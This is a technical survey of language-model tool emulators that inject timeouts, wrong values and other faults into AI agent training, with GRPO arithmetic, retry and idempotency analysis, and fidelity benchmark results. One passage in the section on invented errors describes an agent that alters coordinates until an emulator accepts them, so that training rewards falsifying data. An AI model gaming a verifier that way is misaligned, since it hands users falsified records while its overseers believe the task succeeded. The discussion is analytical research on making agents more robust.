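# Language-Model Tool Emulators as Generators of Faults for Training AI Agents

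## Tool emulators and tool faults

A tool emulator is a language model that simulates the software an AI agent uses. The agent is also a language model, and it works through a task over many steps, calling tools such as search engines, databases and booking systems and reading their replies. During testing or training, developers can route those calls to the emulator, which writes replies that look like the software's. The emulator can also write the replies software gives when it breaks, so the agent can practice handling them.

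When a user asks when their flight to Lisbon leaves, an agent might call a tool named get_reservation with the booking code. An emulator, rather than an airline database, receives the call, along with a description of the tool and instructions that put the flight on 14 March. It writes a short structured record with the passenger's name, the flight number, the destination and the date. In another run of the same task, its instructions call for a failure, so it writes that the request timed out after 30 seconds. In a third run, it returns the same record but with the date 15 March, and a user given that date would arrive at the airport a day late.

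A tool call is the text in which the agent names a tool and supplies its arguments, and the response is the text that comes back. A fault is a response that differs from what the working tool would have returned. The timeout is a loud fault, because the response itself shows that something went wrong. The record with the wrong date is a silent fault, because it is well formed and plausible but false. A rollout is one complete attempt at the task, and it is called faulted if it contains an injected fault and clean if it doesn't. When the rollout ends, a verifier decides whether it succeeded and so sets the reward, the number from which the agent learns. Some verifiers are programs that inspect the final contents of a database, and others are language models that read the whole transcript. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (Tang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses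 one model of 8 billion parameters for nearly everything. The model invents the tasks, plays the user, emulates the tools and grades the result as −1, 0 or 1.

In a notation close to theirs, the emulator produces a response like this:

$$o_t \sim P_\Phi(\,\cdot \mid \Omega,\, h_t,\, a_t)$$

Here $a_t$ is the agent's call at step $t$, $h_t$ is everything that happened before it, and $\Omega$ is the emulator's instructions, which in Tang and colleagues' system include the list of tools and the user's goal. Tang and colleagues append the call to the history and use one symbol for both. $P_\Phi$ is the probability that the emulator, a model with weights $\Phi$, assigns to each possible text. The sign ∼ means that the response $o_t$ is drawn at random according to these probabilities, so the same call can return different text each time.

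To produce faults, the developer only has to add an instruction to $\Omega$ that makes timeouts or wrong dates likely. But the formula has no term for the facts. In the standard mathematical description of an environment, which the survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) sets out, a response depends on the agent's action and on a hidden state, meaning what is true in the world at that moment. The bare emulator has only text, so whether seat 14C is free depends on what the instructions and the history imply. If they imply nothing, the emulator makes something up.

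### What can stand behind a response

Emulation is one of several ways to expose an agent to a fault. The most faithful way is to call the real tool and let it fail. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) have agents work on a real filesystem, real SQLite databases and a live local web server, so a "permission denied" error comes from the operating system. Even in this realistic setup, only three of the nine fault types arise that way. They inject the other six, using the wording the real component would use.

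A hand-coded mock is a program that imitates the tool. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) takes Python versions of a file system, a trading interface and a travel-booking service from a public benchmark and wraps them in a layer that inserts a fault into one response per trial. For silent faults, the layer changes a number by 20 to 60 percent, removes an element from a list, or gives a field a different value. The tool's underlying state remains as a successful call would have left it. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) fixes the faulty response for each task in advance, so every agent that encounters the fault reads identical text. Mocks take little compute to run and repeat exactly, but someone has to write code for each tool. A rule such as Kraishan's also changes numbers without regard to what they mean, so the same 40 percent increase that gives a believable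 room rate can turn month 12 into a month that does not exist.

A language model can also alter the response of a tool that really ran. In *Learning to Act under Noise*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) have a program execute the call, then pass its output to a model that replaces it with an error, cuts it short, makes it misleading or pads it with needless detail. They write this as $\tilde{o}_t = \pi_{\text{noise}}(o_t)$, where $o_t$ is the true output and $\tilde{o}_t$ is what the agent sees. A developer can compare the two to check exactly what the model changed. When an emulator invents a wrong date, there may be no correct date on record to compare it with. But an emulator needs only a tool's description, so it can cover more tools. In *CM2*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026) train an agent with more than 5,000 tools, replaying recorded responses where they have them and emulating the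 rest.

### Kinds of fault

Faults differ in whether they are loud (they show an error) or silent, whether they persist when the agent retries, and whether the call changed anything in the world. Zhu and colleagues combine the first two properties into four cases that require different behaviour. The agent should retry if the fault is temporary, but if it persists, the agent should use another tool or, if there is none, stop and report the problem. If the fault is silent, the agent must first notice it, and agents often don't. Kraishan's agents treated 91.3 percent of loud faults as a problem but only 58.8 percent of silent ones. In the test bed of Kaynar and colleagues, timeouts, network errors and locked databases clear on half of all retries, while missing files, refused permissions and truncated results persist on every retry.

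The effect on the world is the hardest of these properties to infer from a response. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) notes that after a timeout, the call may have failed before it ran, may still be running, or may have finished without its result showing up yet. Retrying completes the task in the first case but duplicates the action in the other two. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tests this ambiguity in a sandbox of six simulated services, where timeout messages are byte-for-byte identical whether or not the payment went through. The strongest models duplicated an action in 0.5 percent of episodes when checking the records could show whether the request had gone through, and in 56 percent when the request was still in flight.

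Li also proves that checking first cannot always prevent a request from taking effect twice. If a request is lost, the agent must eventually resend it or the task never gets done. A slow request looks identical to a lost one until it takes effect, so if the delay is long enough, the agent resends it too, and both requests take effect. The tool can prevent this by supporting an idempotency key, a label attached to a request so that the service carries it out only once, however often it arrives.

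Silent faults can also mislead an agent about the state of the world. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) lists two such faults as possible future additions to its tests: the silent no-op, where a tool reports success but has done nothing, and the stale result, where the tool works but returns an old snapshot. The table draws on these sources.

| Fault | Announces itself | If the agent retries | State of the world | What works |
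|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service briefly unavailable | yes | clears after a wait | unchanged | wait, then retry |
| Permission denied | yes | persists | unchanged | another route, or an honest report |
| Timeout, request never ran | yes | task completes | unchanged | check, then send again |
| Timeout, request ran but reply lost | yes | action happens twice | changed | check, then leave it |
| Timeout, request still running | yes | action happens twice | changes later | send again with the same key |
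| Truncated result | no | persists | unchanged | notice, then find the data elsewhere |
| Silent no-op | no | may persist | unchanged, though the response reports success | check the result |
| Request delivered twice | no | no reason to retry | changed twice | attach a key from the start |

### Learning from a group of attempts

Many of the systems that train agents against emulators use group-based reinforcement learning, most often a method named group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The agent attempts one task several times, the verifier scores each attempt, and the training program compares each score with the group's average:

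$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

The reward of attempt $i$ is $r_i$, the group's mean is $\mu$ and its standard deviation is $\sigma$. Training makes the choices in an attempt more likely if its advantage $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose two of eight attempts succeed and earn 1, while the others earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each success gets +1.73 and each failure −0.58. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean and the agent learns nothing from the task. An older method, proximal policy optimization, trains a second network to estimate the expected reward, whereas GRPO uses the group average. The update should count only the agent's own words, so *ZeroSearch* (Sun, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) masks out the text that the emulator wrote.

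Faults complicate the comparison between attempts. Suppose four clean attempts all succeed, and one of four faulted attempts recovers. The recovery scores +0.77 when compared with all eight attempts, the same as each clean success. If clean and faulted attempts are compared separately, the recovery scores +1.73 and the clean successes score 0. Chen and colleagues compute the averages separately, so the agent gets credit for handling a fault and no penalty for encountering one.

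### From testing to training

Emulated tools came into use in 2023, for both testing and training. In *ToolAlpaca* (2023), Tang, Deng and colleagues had language models play the user, the assistant and the tool, then fine-tuned smaller models on the resulting 3,938 examples of tool use. ToolEmu, from the same year, used GPT-4 to emulate 311 tools to test whether agents would do something risky. It cut the time for a test from about eight hours in a real sandbox to about 15 minutes, according to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026). ToolEmu also had an adversarial emulator, which *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) describes as setting up situations likely to make the agent fail.

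Emulators were next used to keep benchmarks working after the online services behind them disappeared. *StableToolBench* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) replaced those services with a store of past responses, and used GPT-4 Turbo to generate a response when neither the store nor the live service could supply one. *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI* (2025) used models trained specifically to imitate tools instead of general-purpose ones.

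Reinforcement learning with emulators followed in 2025. In ZeroSearch, a language model simulates the search engine, and changing one word in its prompt switches its output between useful and noisy documents. Sun and colleagues raise the share of noisy documents as training progresses. Later that year, *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to office software and customer-service tools. Training on tool failures developed over the same period, at first without emulators. *PALADIN* (2025) injects errors into recorded sessions and has a stronger model write the recovery.

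### Why invent faults

Real tool faults are common overall, although the usual argument for invented faults is that real ones are rare, costly and hard to repeat. When Guo and colleagues tried the online services behind a popular benchmark in early 2024, only 44.4 percent of calls succeeded. *Agent-Reflex* (2026) draws on a log of 177,700 tool returns from nine benchmarks, of which 24,510, or about 14 percent, were errors. But a service that has shut down fails the same way every time, and the less common kinds of failure are too rare for an agent to learn from, so the Agent-Reflex training procedure balances its injected errors across eight families. These counts also leave out silent faults, which are not logged as errors.

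Cost is the stronger argument. Sun and colleagues estimate that a training run can send hundreds of thousands of queries to a paid search service, and a duplicate payment made while training on a real payment service spends real money. Real services often restrict access, as *Agent-World* (2026) points out, and hand-built substitutes are expensive. Repeatability matters because GRPO learns from groups of attempts, and a group is informative only if its attempts face comparable faults. Nobody can make a real server fail in the same way eight times on request, but an emulator can at least receive the same fault instruction each time, though the wording of its responses will vary.

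A line of code can return a plain timeout, so that fault doesn't require a language model. An emulator is useful when no working version of the tool exists, or when a fault has to fit the task to be convincing, like the wrong departure date.

A language model may generate faults that real tools would not produce. Kaynar and colleagues object to canned error messages because real operating-system errors differ from them. They were discussing simple simulations, but the same concern applies to language models. ToolEmu gives some idea of the scale of the problem, since human reviewers confirmed only 68.8 percent of the agent failures it found as real-world risks. That figure concerns risky agent behaviour and doesn't directly measure the realism of tool errors.

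Tang, Huang and colleagues defend their small emulator by arguing that it need not copy reality. An agent learning to use a weather tool has to pick the right tool, pass the right city and read the answer correctly, whether or not it really rained in Seattle that day. This argument is persuasive for correct responses but much weaker for faults, because the agent has to learn what a given failure means and what to do about it. Suppose the emulator answers a booking request with a timeout, and the agent then asks for a list of the user's bookings. The emulator has to decide only at that point whether the booking exists, and nothing in the formula makes it decide as a real airline's system would. If bookings that time out never go through in training, the agent learns to resend the request at once, and with a real airline the user may end up paying for two seats.

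## How an emulator answers a tool call

A tool emulator is often a small pipeline that includes a language model. Code may check the call first, and the emulator may then look for a suitable reply in a store of earlier responses. The model writes a new reply only if the store has none. Each step can produce unintended errors, which the agent sees in the same form as the faults meant to train it.

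### From call to response

Suppose an agent calls a tool named search_flights to find a trip from Boston to Lisbon, leaving on 14 March and returning on 10 March. The emulator first checks the call against the tool's schema, the formal list of its parameters and their types. The call passes because both dates are present and well formed. But the return date is before the departure date, and code will miss that error unless somebody has written a rule for it.

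*SynthTools* (Castellani, Ye and colleagues, 2025) checks every call twice for this reason. Code verifies the tool's name, the required parameters and their types. A prompted model then looks for contradictions within the call, or between the call and a written record of the task's current state. If a check fails, the emulator returns a message about the first problem, with a status code like those of web services. An error is the right reply to the flight search and isn't a fault, because the working tool would have returned one too.

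A second language model judged 8 to 10 of the emulator's responses for each tool. It rated the emulator's handling as correct for 95.9 percent of calls that broke the schema, 83.6 percent of calls that broke a rule about meaning, and 82.5 percent of valid calls. Of the mistakes, 58.3 percent were errors returned for valid calls, 31.5 percent had the right status but the wrong content, and only 10 percent accepted an invalid call. Mistakes on valid calls came mainly from incomplete tool descriptions, which forced the emulator to invent the behaviour they left out. Castellani and colleagues removed the tools with more than one mistake, which left 73,883 of 85,447.

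If the call passes, the emulator can look for a stored response. An exact match is safe to return as long as nothing the agent has done since would change the answer. A near match takes judgement, which *Firefly* (Lu, Wang et al., 2026) leaves to a language model. The model may treat two searches as the same call if they differ only in whether a search term is singular or plural. If such a model also treated 14 March and 15 March as the same, the agent would get a well-formed list of flights for the wrong day, which is a silent fault.

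When no stored response fits the call, a model writes one. It can get a price wrong, contradict an earlier response, or report a failure for no reason. It can also contradict itself within a single response. One example from Castellani and colleagues pairs the status code for success with the text "Error: Invalid regulation ID".

The last step before the response goes back to the agent is a format check, which catches broken structure, such as a missing bracket, but not errors in content, such as a wrong price. Without such a check, a few malformed responses get through. In Firefly, 34 of the 5,270 responses that should have been in JSON, a standard format for structured data, could not be read. Castellani and colleagues can also have their judge model review each response and request another attempt if it finds a mistake. The judge was right in 680 of 698 test cases.

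### How five systems divide the work

In Simia, Li and colleagues' system for office and customer-service tools, one reasoning model does nearly all of this in a single pass. Its prompt contains the tool specifications, the history so far and a reference trajectory, which is a record of one complete session. For customer-service tasks, the prompt also includes instructions to check the call's format, look for a related result in the reference, and generate something reasonable if there is none. In one example, the agent requests a customer's details, which the reference doesn't include, so the model makes up an email address, a street address and a date of birth to fit the reservation already in the conversation. The same model, OpenAI's o4-mini, also decides at the end whether the agent succeeded.

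A model trained to emulate tools can be much smaller. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *GTM*, fine-tuned a model of 1.5 billion parameters on synthetic calls and responses for more than 20,000 tools. Training an agent to search the web took about 5,300 seconds with GTM and 33,100 with a real search service, and the agents' best scores were nearly equal, at 0.418 and 0.424. But the test favored GTM, which received the correct answer to each question while the agent trained and wrote its search results around that answer. When GTM emulated a retrieval tool unlike any in its own training data, the agent improved for about 40 steps before its performance collapsed. Switching to the real tool after 30 steps avoided the collapse.

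GTM's training data also includes errors, all made by the caller: a parameter of the wrong type, a missing parameter, an extra parameter, or an invalid value. These examples train the model to explain what is wrong with a call, but not to imitate a server that is down.

ToolEnv, the training environment that Yue, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *ParaAgent*, is built around 50,011 tool interfaces and does include service failures. It first applies rules that validate the call and sometimes inject a rate limit or a network failure. If a valid call matches an entry in the cache, ToolEnv returns the cached response. Otherwise a 14-billion-parameter model, trained on 241,949 request-response pairs, writes a response, which ToolEnv adds to the cache. Yue and colleagues set the injection rate at 5 percent when they generated the example sessions that start the agent's training. These sessions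 average 3.5 tool calls, so if the rate applies to each call, roughly one session in six contained an injected fault.

Firefly relies most heavily on recorded data. Lu and colleagues had a strong model explore 993 real tools, stored every call and response, and then wrote 5,144 tasks whose answers appear in those records. They kept only tools that keep no memory between calls, so no call could make a stored response out of date. During training, the emulator returns the stored output when a call exactly matches a record. Otherwise, a language model picks an equivalent record, adapts a close one, or returns an error if the call differs in meaning from every retrieved record. Of the 124,765 calls made during testing, 33.1 percent matched exactly, 18.4 percent got an equivalent record, 13.8 percent got an adapted response and 34.7 percent got an error.

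The table gives the agents' scores in percent. The tests differ, so scores are comparable only within a row. τ²-Bench covers customer service, OfficeBench covers office software, and ToolBench and ACEBench cover tool use more broadly.

| System and test | Before training | After training on example sessions | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simia, τ²-Bench | 23.8 | 49.3 | 51.0 |
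| Simia, OfficeBench | 19.2 | 42.6 | 49.6 |
| ToolEnv, ToolBench | 22.1 | 31.9 | 49.7 |
| Firefly, its own test | 28.1 | 38.5 (separate run) | 41.5 |
| GTM, web search | 32.8 | – | 41.8 |
| SynthTools, ACEBench | 58.3 | 65.1 | – |

On customer service, nearly all of Simia's benefit comes from the example sessions, which Li and colleagues' models wrote from start to finish. Training on about 90,000 sessions raised one agent's score by 25.5 points, and reinforcement learning against the emulator added only 1.7. Reinforcement learning added 2.7 points to a second agent's score. Since τ²-Bench has between 50 and 115 tasks in each domain, 1.7 points is one or two more solved tasks per domain. ToolEnv's agent gained far more from reinforcement learning, 17.8 points, but it had trained on only 10,906 example sessions, so it had more room to improve. Its rewards were also more detailed, so the larger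 gain doesn't show that ToolEnv is the better emulator.

Simia's gain on OfficeBench was larger, at 7.0 points. The agent trained with the emulator solved 64.7 percent of the benchmark's two-application tasks, against 60.8 percent for the agent trained with the real software. Li and colleagues illustrate the difference between the emulator and the real software with error messages. The real software returned a short, fixed message, while the emulator explained the conflict, such as an overlap with a lunch break. These explanations make errors easier to learn from, but an agent won't get them when it uses real software.

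### When the same call gets different answers

Reinforcement learning compares several attempts at one task, and an emulator that draws its responses at random can distort the comparison. Suppose eight attempts make an identical call asking for seats on the morning flight. The emulator reports available seats in three attempts, where the agent books one and succeeds, and a full flight in the other five, where the agent fails. The GRPO formula gives the three successes an advantage of +1.29 and the five failures −0.77, although the agent did nothing differently before the responses diverged. The effects on the probability of the identical call roughly cancel out, but if the successful attempts happened to open with a longer plan, training makes longer plans more likely.

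Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mock Worlds, Real Skills*, identify this as a threat to stable training: the same action in the same situation can get updates of different sizes, or even opposite signs. A standard identity separates the two sources of reward differences. If $c$ is the agent's choice at some step and $r$ is the final reward, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(r) = \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[r \mid c]\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(r \mid c)\big]$$

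The first term on the right is the variation that the choice explains. The second is the variation among attempts that made the same choice, which includes chance differences in the emulator's responses and whatever the agent did later. Suppose the agent asks only about the morning flight in half the attempts and succeeds in 40 percent of them, while in the other half it asks about any flight that day and succeeds in 60 percent. The total variance is 0.25, of which the choice explains 0.01. If the emulator instead always reports that the morning flight is full and the afternoon flight has seats, and the agent succeeds whenever it asks about the whole day and fails otherwise, the choice explains all of the variance. Independent chance differences average out over enough attempts, so they mainly slow learning, but every attempt takes computing time.

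The remedy is to remember. For each task, Lyu and colleagues keep a list of the calls made so far and the responses given, shared by all 16 attempts:

$$\mathcal{M} = \{(u_i, y_i)\}, \qquad u_i = (\text{tool}_i, \text{arguments}_i)$$

When a new call $u$ arrives, the emulator looks for an entry with the same meaning and reuses its response $y$. If there is none, it writes a response and adds the pair to the list. With 16 attempts of 10 calls each, the list could reach 160 entries, but after training it averaged about 30, which is short enough to fit in the emulator's prompt. The same model can therefore match the call and write the response in one pass. Lyu and colleagues say the list makes training significantly more stable, but they don't compare training with and without it. They also tried an emulator with 235 billion parameters instead of 30 billion, and it produced no better agents.

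Storing responses can make temporary faults permanent. A retry after a timeout is the same call, so if stored responses are matched on the call alone, the retry gets the timeout again. A developer can avoid this by injecting temporary faults in a separate layer and not storing them. Storing responses also preserves the emulator's mistakes. If the emulator wrongly reports that a flight is full, every later attempt gets the same report. This keeps the comparison between attempts fair, but if the mistake blocks the only route to success, all the attempts fail and the agent learns nothing from the task.

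### Deliberate and accidental faults

Of the systems above, only ToolEnv injects faults on purpose, but all of them can produce accidental faults, some of them silent. After extra training, GTM could stand in for a tool that compiles and runs code for graphics cards. It predicted with 90.65 percent accuracy whether the code would compile, so in about one case in eleven it passed code that would not compile or rejected code that would.

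Other unintended errors look exactly like deliberate faults. The prompt for ToolEnv's response model lists a network error among the errors the model may return, so an agent can't tell whether a rule injected the error or the model made it up. In Firefly, these errors usually come from gaps in the records. The real tool would often return some answer even to a misguided call, such as a lookup of the wrong company, but Firefly returns an error if no record fits.

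One of Firefly's tasks asks whether amazon.com or netflix.com was registered first, and the recorded solution calls the whois_lookup tool once for each domain. Suppose a second tool, domain_history, also gives registration dates, and the agent calls it for netflix.com. That call was never recorded, so the emulator replies "Tool error". Now suppose the call was recorded, but the developer has injected a brief outage that returns the same message. The agent sees the same history and the same text in both cases. It should wait and repeat the call after the outage, but switch to whois_lookup if the record is missing, because repeating the call will never work.

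How the agent learns to respond to errors depends on which cause is more common. Suppose a developer added temporary faults to Firefly at ToolEnv's rate of 5 percent. Of every 100 calls, 5 would fail by design, and 34.7 percent of the other 95, or about 33, would fail because no record fitted. Repeating the call would help after only 5 of these roughly 38 errors. The agent would therefore learn to change its call after an error, even when a real service is briefly down and it should wait and try the same call again.

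Lu and colleagues argue that the emulator's errors seldom penalize a valid approach, because they fall mostly on calls that were wrong anyway. Their evidence is that 66.8 percent of calls in failed attempts differed greatly from the recorded ones, compared with 13.8 percent in successful attempts. But the same pattern would appear if the emulator caused the failures by rejecting valid calls. It is more reassuring that the recorded solution always stays available, so an agent can recover from a rejected call, and that training carried over to tools outside Firefly, raising the agent's success rate on a separate set of file-system tasks from 40 to 60 percent.

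An accidental fault does more harm when the agent has no other way to complete the task, because the agent should then report the problem. Yue and colleagues score such a report at −0.5, the same as an invented answer, and base their judge's instructions on the assumption that every task can be completed. An accidental fault can make that assumption false without anyone noticing. The pipeline can keep a log, hidden from the agent, of which step produced each response. The developer can then discard attempts that failed because of a missing record or an invented error before they affect training.

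## How closely emulated responses and errors match real ones

Researchers test a tool emulator by sending it calls whose real results they already have and comparing its results with the real ones. For example, when an agent asks an airline's booking service to cancel a reservation, the real service replies with a short confirmation, marks the reservation as cancelled, adds a refund record and frees the seat. An emulator can match the confirmation word for word and still list the seat as taken in the agent's next search, so whether it passes depends on whether the test compares only the confirmation or later results too.

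### Four meanings of fidelity

Fidelity is how closely emulated responses and state changes match those of the real tool in four respects. The outcome is right if the emulator reports success when the real tool would succeed and an error when it would fail. The text is right if the response has the same content and format as the real tool's. The state change is right if the call leaves the same things true as the real tool would, such as whether a seat is still free. The frequency is right if, over many calls, each outcome occurs as often as it does with the real tool.

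Suppose the real tool, in state $s$, answers a call with the response $o$ and leaves the world in state $s'$. The emulator answers with $\hat{o}$ and implies the state $\hat{s}'$. If $z$ labels a response as a success or an error, the four properties are

$$z(\hat{o}) = z(o), \qquad \hat{o} = o, \qquad \hat{s}' = s', \qquad \Pr[z(\hat{o}) = \text{error}] = \Pr[z(o) = \text{error}]$$

Unlike the other equations, which apply to a single call, the last equation applies to many. If the real tool fails on 5 calls in 100, an emulator that also fails on 5 satisfies the last equation, even if they are not the same 5.

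### Exact comparison of text and state

*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) scores text and state separately. Liu and colleagues started with 191 environments, Python programs that act as tools, such as a fund manager's portfolio system or a login service. GPT-4o-mini used these tools for up to 30 steps per environment while a program recorded the state before and after every call. Liu and colleagues then chose 400 of these recorded calls from 167 environments.

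For each call, the model under test receives the complete state beforehand, the call itself and the tool's source code. It has to write the response and list every change to the state, written $\hat{\Delta}$. A program applies the listed changes to the old state and compares the result with the real new state:

$$\text{text match} = \mathbf{1}[\hat{o} = o], \qquad \text{state match} = \mathbf{1}[\text{Apply}(s, \hat{\Delta}) = s']$$

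The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the equation in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. A single wrong character therefore reduces the text score to 0, as a single wrong field does the state score. This scoring is strict, but the models get more information than most tool emulators, which usually see a description of the tool and the history of the session. The table gives the percentage of exact matches for the seven models tested. Their developers have since replaced some of them with stronger models.

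| Model | Text, failed calls | State, failed calls | State, 1–2 changes | State, 3–6 changes | State, 7–12 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 85 | 100 | 22 | 8.5 | 4 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 90 | 100 | 46 | 17 | 24 |
| GPT-5.4 | 90 | 100 | 40 | 17.5 | 26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95 | 100 | 48 | 17.5 | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15 | 100 | 40 | 12 | 16 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 80 | 100 | 50 | 16 | 22 |
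| GLM-5 | 90 | 100 | 44 | 14 | 28 |

Models predict the new state much less accurately when a call changes several fields. Liu and colleagues confirmed this on a larger set with 100 calls for each number of changes. The models got the state right on 53 to 81 percent of calls with one change, 22 to 39 percent with two, and 1 to 6 percent with five. Scores rose to between 6 and 24 percent at seven changes because many of those calls repeat a single pattern. For example, blocking a rental property for ten days in a row makes ten changes that differ only in the date.

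Some of the failures were unavoidable because they depended on values that exist only once the code runs, such as clock times and generated record numbers. Such values appear in about a quarter of the wrong predictions with three or more changes. For example, one call checks a one-time login code and changes five fields, including the time of the check. Qwen3.5 named all five fields and got four of the values right, but its time was 34 seconds off, so the whole prediction counted as wrong. Among the rest, a common error is omitting an additional record that the call creates, such as a log entry. When a wrong prediction should have included such records, the models left them out in 68 to 79 percent of cases.

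The response often looks correct even when the state is wrong. On calls with five changes, GLM-5 matched the text exactly in 90 percent of cases and the state in 2 percent. In the cancelled flight example, the emulator would confirm the cancellation perfectly but leave the seat occupied. If it answers later calls from that wrong state, the agent receives an unplanned, silent fault.

Letting the models reason before they answered raised the range of state scores across all 400 calls from 32.5–42.3 percent to 39.0–43.5 percent, but on calls that change the state, even the best model reached only 24.7 percent. DeepSeek-V3.2 gained the most on those calls, rising from 10 to 19 percent. Reasoning helped more with format. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had often returned a bare message instead of a structured record, and with reasoning its overall text score rose from 25.5 to 65.3 percent.

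Because 100 of the 400 calls change nothing, these overall state scores are less impressive. An emulator that never listed any changes would score 25 percent overall and 100 percent on failed calls. Several models listed no changes on calls that should have altered many fields, so their perfect state scores on failed calls are weak evidence that they accounted for the failure.

### Missed errors and invented errors

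Matching the text of an error is harder than leaving the state unchanged, but EnvSimBench has only 20 failed calls to test it on. Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched three of them, and its misses were mostly due to format. It returned the words "Security not found" where the real tool returned a record with a success field set to false and a message field. It also made a more serious mistake, reporting a workout as scheduled when the real call had failed. The other six models matched 16 to 19 of the 20. With so few calls, even 19 matches are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 76 to 99 percent, so the ranking of these six models means little.

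An emulator can also report an error that the real tool would never raise. One call in EnvSimBench records three wildlife sightings, made about 12 days apart, and the tool's code accepts them all. DeepSeek-V3.2 rejected them as duplicates made within one minute. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5 rejected the latitudes as invalid, including 38.75, which is a valid latitude. Another call marks a task as completed. The state in the prompt listed the task as in progress, but DeepSeek-V3.2 replied that it was already complete, Gemini 3.1 Pro replied that it depended on unfinished work, and MiniMax-M2.7 replied that it didn't exist.

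Liu and colleagues think the models relied on how such software usually works instead of on the code they were given. These errors look believable because real databases often refuse duplicates. But an agent that receives the latitude error has nothing to correct. If it changes the coordinates until the emulator accepts them, and the verifier doesn't detect the change, training rewards it for falsifying the data.

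Invented errors can be very common when the emulator has only documentation to work from. In *MCP-Persona*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) replayed 50 recorded calls to Lark, a workplace app for messages and calendars. Half of the calls had originally succeeded and half had failed. Before each call, they rebuilt the state the real service had been in, so that a missing user or calendar couldn't cause a mismatch. A language model then judged from each full response whether the call had succeeded, because a real server may return a success flag in a response that also contains an error code.

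The documentation-only emulator got the outcome right for 29 of the 50 calls. Coin flips would get at least 29 right about one time in six. The emulator accepted 8 of the 25 calls that should have failed and rejected 13 of the 25 that should have succeeded. Castellani and colleagues found a similar pattern in SynthTools, where most of the emulator's mistakes were errors returned for valid calls.

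Missed errors were a bigger problem in *Gecko* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which describes an emulator where an agent rehearses a task before using the real tools. In a test with simple tools, the emulator's checks accepted every valid call and caught every call with a missing argument or a wrong type. But they caught only 63 to 71 percent of errors in meaning, depending on the model that did the checking. One such error is passing "Apple Inc." to a stock-price tool that expects the ticker symbol AAPL. If the emulator misses it, the agent gets a believable price where the real tool might have returned an error, so it has no reason to correct its call.

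### What the emulator can read

Wang and colleagues also built a much better substitute for Lark. They sent valid calls and deliberately broken ones to the live service, then had a language model write Python programs that reproduced the recorded results. These programs got the outcome right for 47 of the 50 calls. Their text was also closer to Lark's, scoring 0.87 on METEOR, a measure of text similarity that runs from 0 to 1. The documentation-only emulator scored 0.32 and returned generic error messages in place of Lark's own error codes.

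The programs were based on better evidence than the language model that answered calls directly, because documentation often leaves out the rules by which a service rejects a call. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that code is the better way to emulate a service.

*MIRAGE* (Zhang, 2026) uses a language model to stand in for microservices, the small programs that call one another inside a larger web application. The model answered every request, and Zhang varied what it could read. Zhang tested MIRAGE on 110 scenarios, each a sequence of requests. A scenario passed only if the status codes and structure of every response matched the real service's and a further check accepted the values that the calling program reads. MIRAGE passed 93 percent of scenarios when the model could read the service's source code and 18 percent when it could not.

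One service declines any payment above $100. Two older methods, which build their answers from recorded traffic, approved a payment of $100.01 because no recording contained a refusal. They passed at most 1 percent of the scenarios. A language model that reads the code can find the limit and apply it to new amounts.

When the source code was missing, a stronger model helped only a little, but a single example response raised the share of scenarios with the right status codes and structure from 33 to 77 percent. The example mostly fixes the format, though. An example of an approved payment doesn't show the $100 limit, so an emulator given one may return a correctly formatted approval for a payment that the real service would decline.

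MIRAGE's 93 percent seems to conflict with EnvSimBench, where models that also had the source code got the state right on fewer than a quarter of the calls that changed it. But EnvSimBench compares every stored field, including log entries that callers may never read, while MIRAGE's test checks only what the calling program can see and allows harmless differences in value. MIRAGE was also given the order of the requests in advance, though not their results. Most tool emulators have a description but no source code, so the 18 percent figure is closer to their situation.

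### Scoring with a model judge

Exact comparison counts a timestamp that is 34 seconds off and a payment that never happened as equal errors. A language model acting as judge can tell them apart. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, uses such a judge in its test set, AgentWorldBench. The set contains 2,170 responses from seven kinds of real systems: terminals, coding tools, search engines, services that agents reach through a shared protocol called MCP, and the screens of phones, browsers and desktop computers.

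The judge, GPT-5.2, compares the emulated response with the real one and gives it separate scores from 1 to 5 for format, factual accuracy, consistency with earlier turns, realism, and completeness without padding. For text-based tools, its instructions also specify how strictly to compare each kind of content. In a terminal, for example, the contents of a file that the agent has just written must match exactly. The version number of already installed software only has to be plausible, and a timestamp only needs a valid format and a reasonable value.

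The best emulator averaged 58.71 out of 100. It was a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters that the team trained for emulation and then used to train agents. GPT-5.4 averaged 58.25. The best score for MCP services was 70.1, but the best for search was only 37.8, because search results depend on pages the emulator can't see. Factual accuracy was the weakest of the five qualities.

For MCP services, the judge checks under factual accuracy whether the emulated response matches the real one in reporting success or an error, and under realism whether an error message follows the real pattern. Averaging these two marks with the others can hide a failure on both. Suppose the real tool returned an error and the emulator reported success in a well-formed record. The response might get 1 for accuracy and 1 for realism, but 5 for format, 5 for consistency and 3 for completeness. Its average would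 be 3, the middle of the scale, even though it would mislead the agent.

The Qwen Team chose the judge with a real-or-simulated test. Each candidate judge read the session so far and the latest action, then two responses in random order, one real and one emulated, and had to pick the real one. The team reasoned that a judge that notices small signs of emulation will also give more accurate marks. They rewrote the judge's instructions until its accuracy settled, then chose GPT-5.2, which had the highest average accuracy of three candidates. They did not use this test to score the emulators.

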